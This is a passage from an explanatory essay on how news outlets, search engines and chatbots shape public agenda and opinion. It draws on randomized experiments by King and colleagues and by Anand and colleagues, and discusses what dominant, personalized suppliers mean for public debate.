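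In each of 35 experiments between October 2014 and March 2016, King and colleagues picked one of 11 policy areas, such as immigration, climate or jobs. Two to five outlets agreed to publish articles on a subject within that area. The researchers then found two consecutive weeks in which they expected similar news and randomly chose one for publishing the articles. In the other week, the outlets worked as usual. The researchers counted Twitter posts about the whole policy area, not just the articles' subject.

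On the first day, the number of posts rose by 19.4%, or about 4,400. Over the week there were 13,166 extra posts, equal to 62.7% of a normal day's discussion or 10.4% of a normal week's. The effect had disappeared by about the sixth day. The number of individual authors rose by 23.9% on the first day, so the extra posts didn't come only from the same users posting more. The increase in posts was similar among Democrats and Republicans, men and women, and people in different regions.

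These effects came from about three extra articles per experiment. The researchers also looked at a few surprise stories in the *New York Times*, without random assignment. One about fracking and drinking water coincided with a one-day jump of more than 300% in discussion of water quality. But a new episode of the television drama *Scandal* set off about a hundred times as much Twitter activity as the articles in the experiments did.

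This is agenda-setting in public, measured by what people chose to discuss. The balance of opinion in the posts also moved 2.3 percentage points toward the opinion in the articles, but King and colleagues point out that different people may have spoken up, without anyone changing their mind. They also say they didn't measure how often real outlets try to move the public in this way, so their experiment, like those with slanted search results, shows only a capacity to influence people.

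A later study suggests that news changes what people believe about the facts far more easily than what they want. In *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets*, Anand, King and colleagues (2025) showed readers of Focus Online, a large German news site, a copy of its front page with either a true or a false story about crime. When the story appeared in the news section, 68.5% of readers who saw the true version, which said that crime had fallen, then answered correctly about crime, compared with 35.2% of those who saw the false version, which said that it had risen. That gap of 33.3 points shrank only to 23.7 when the story was labelled as sponsored content from a site the researchers had made up.

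Effects on attitudes and policy preferences were close to zero for crime and the three other topics tested. Some questions were only loosely related to the stories. A national crime figure may not affect how safe people feel on their own street, or whether they want facial recognition in public places. But readers who saw that unemployment had fallen were also no more likely to agree that the German economy was strong, a question much closer to the story. The readers saw only a few sentences and answered straight away, so the study provides little evidence about the effects of months of reading. It also doesn't show that AI summaries persuade better than newspapers. The summaries tested by Xu and colleagues did shift attitudes, but they argued for one side, while these stories reported a statistic.

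### One supplier, and answers nobody else sees

The outlets in King and colleagues' experiments were small and had many competitors, while Google dominates search. This difference in market share matters even if each source is equally persuasive. Suppose ten newspapers each have a tenth of a town's readers, and a separate coin toss decides whether each paper moves its readers two points for or against the street closure. Most of these shifts cancel out, and the typical net effect on the town is 2 ÷ √10, or about 0.6 points. If one supplier serves everyone, the effect is always the full two points.

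Having several suppliers helps only if they lean in different directions. Journalists often follow one another's stories, and King and colleagues designed their groups of outlets to imitate this. *IssueBench* found that language models from different companies also tend to lean the same way on political issues, so ten chatbots might have nearly the same effect as one.

Personalized output makes a slant harder to challenge. If the local paper runs a misleading front page about the closure, the council can read it and reply. McCombs and Shaw could study the 1968 campaign by collecting the same newspapers and broadcasts that voters saw, but Gauthier and colleagues had to pay several hundred X users to install a browser extension to find out what was in their feeds. If a chatbot gives each of a thousand residents a slightly different answer, the council may never learn that any of the answers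 need correcting.

Privacy may also limit the effect of chatbots. People who read the same front page know that their neighbours have seen it too, which gives them something to talk about. The extra posts that King and colleagues counted were part of a public conversation that others could join. A chatbot's private answer doesn't start that kind of conversation unless the person repeats it, so chatbots could be worse than newspapers at putting an issue on the public agenda, even if they are better at changing one person's mind. No experiment has compared the two.

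The usual reply to worries about a dominant supplier is that people use many sources. The café owner reads the local paper, talks to other traders, and can see for herself how her customers arrive. This objection is strong against experiments in which people read one slanted page and answer questions a few minutes later. It is weaker against the experiment on X, because participants had all their usual sources for seven weeks and their views still moved slightly in the direction of the feed.

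It also matters how people find their other sources. *Influence of Unknown Media on Public Opinion* reports that people tend to avoid news outlets they don't know, but that these outlets influence opinion about as much as established ones when people do read them. Unfamiliar outlets are therefore limited mainly by people not choosing them. A search engine or feed can show such an outlet to people who would never have looked for it, and can also lead them to familiar ones. If the café owner's newspaper and her neighbour both got the claim about lost trade from the same top search result, she has heard it twice from a single source.
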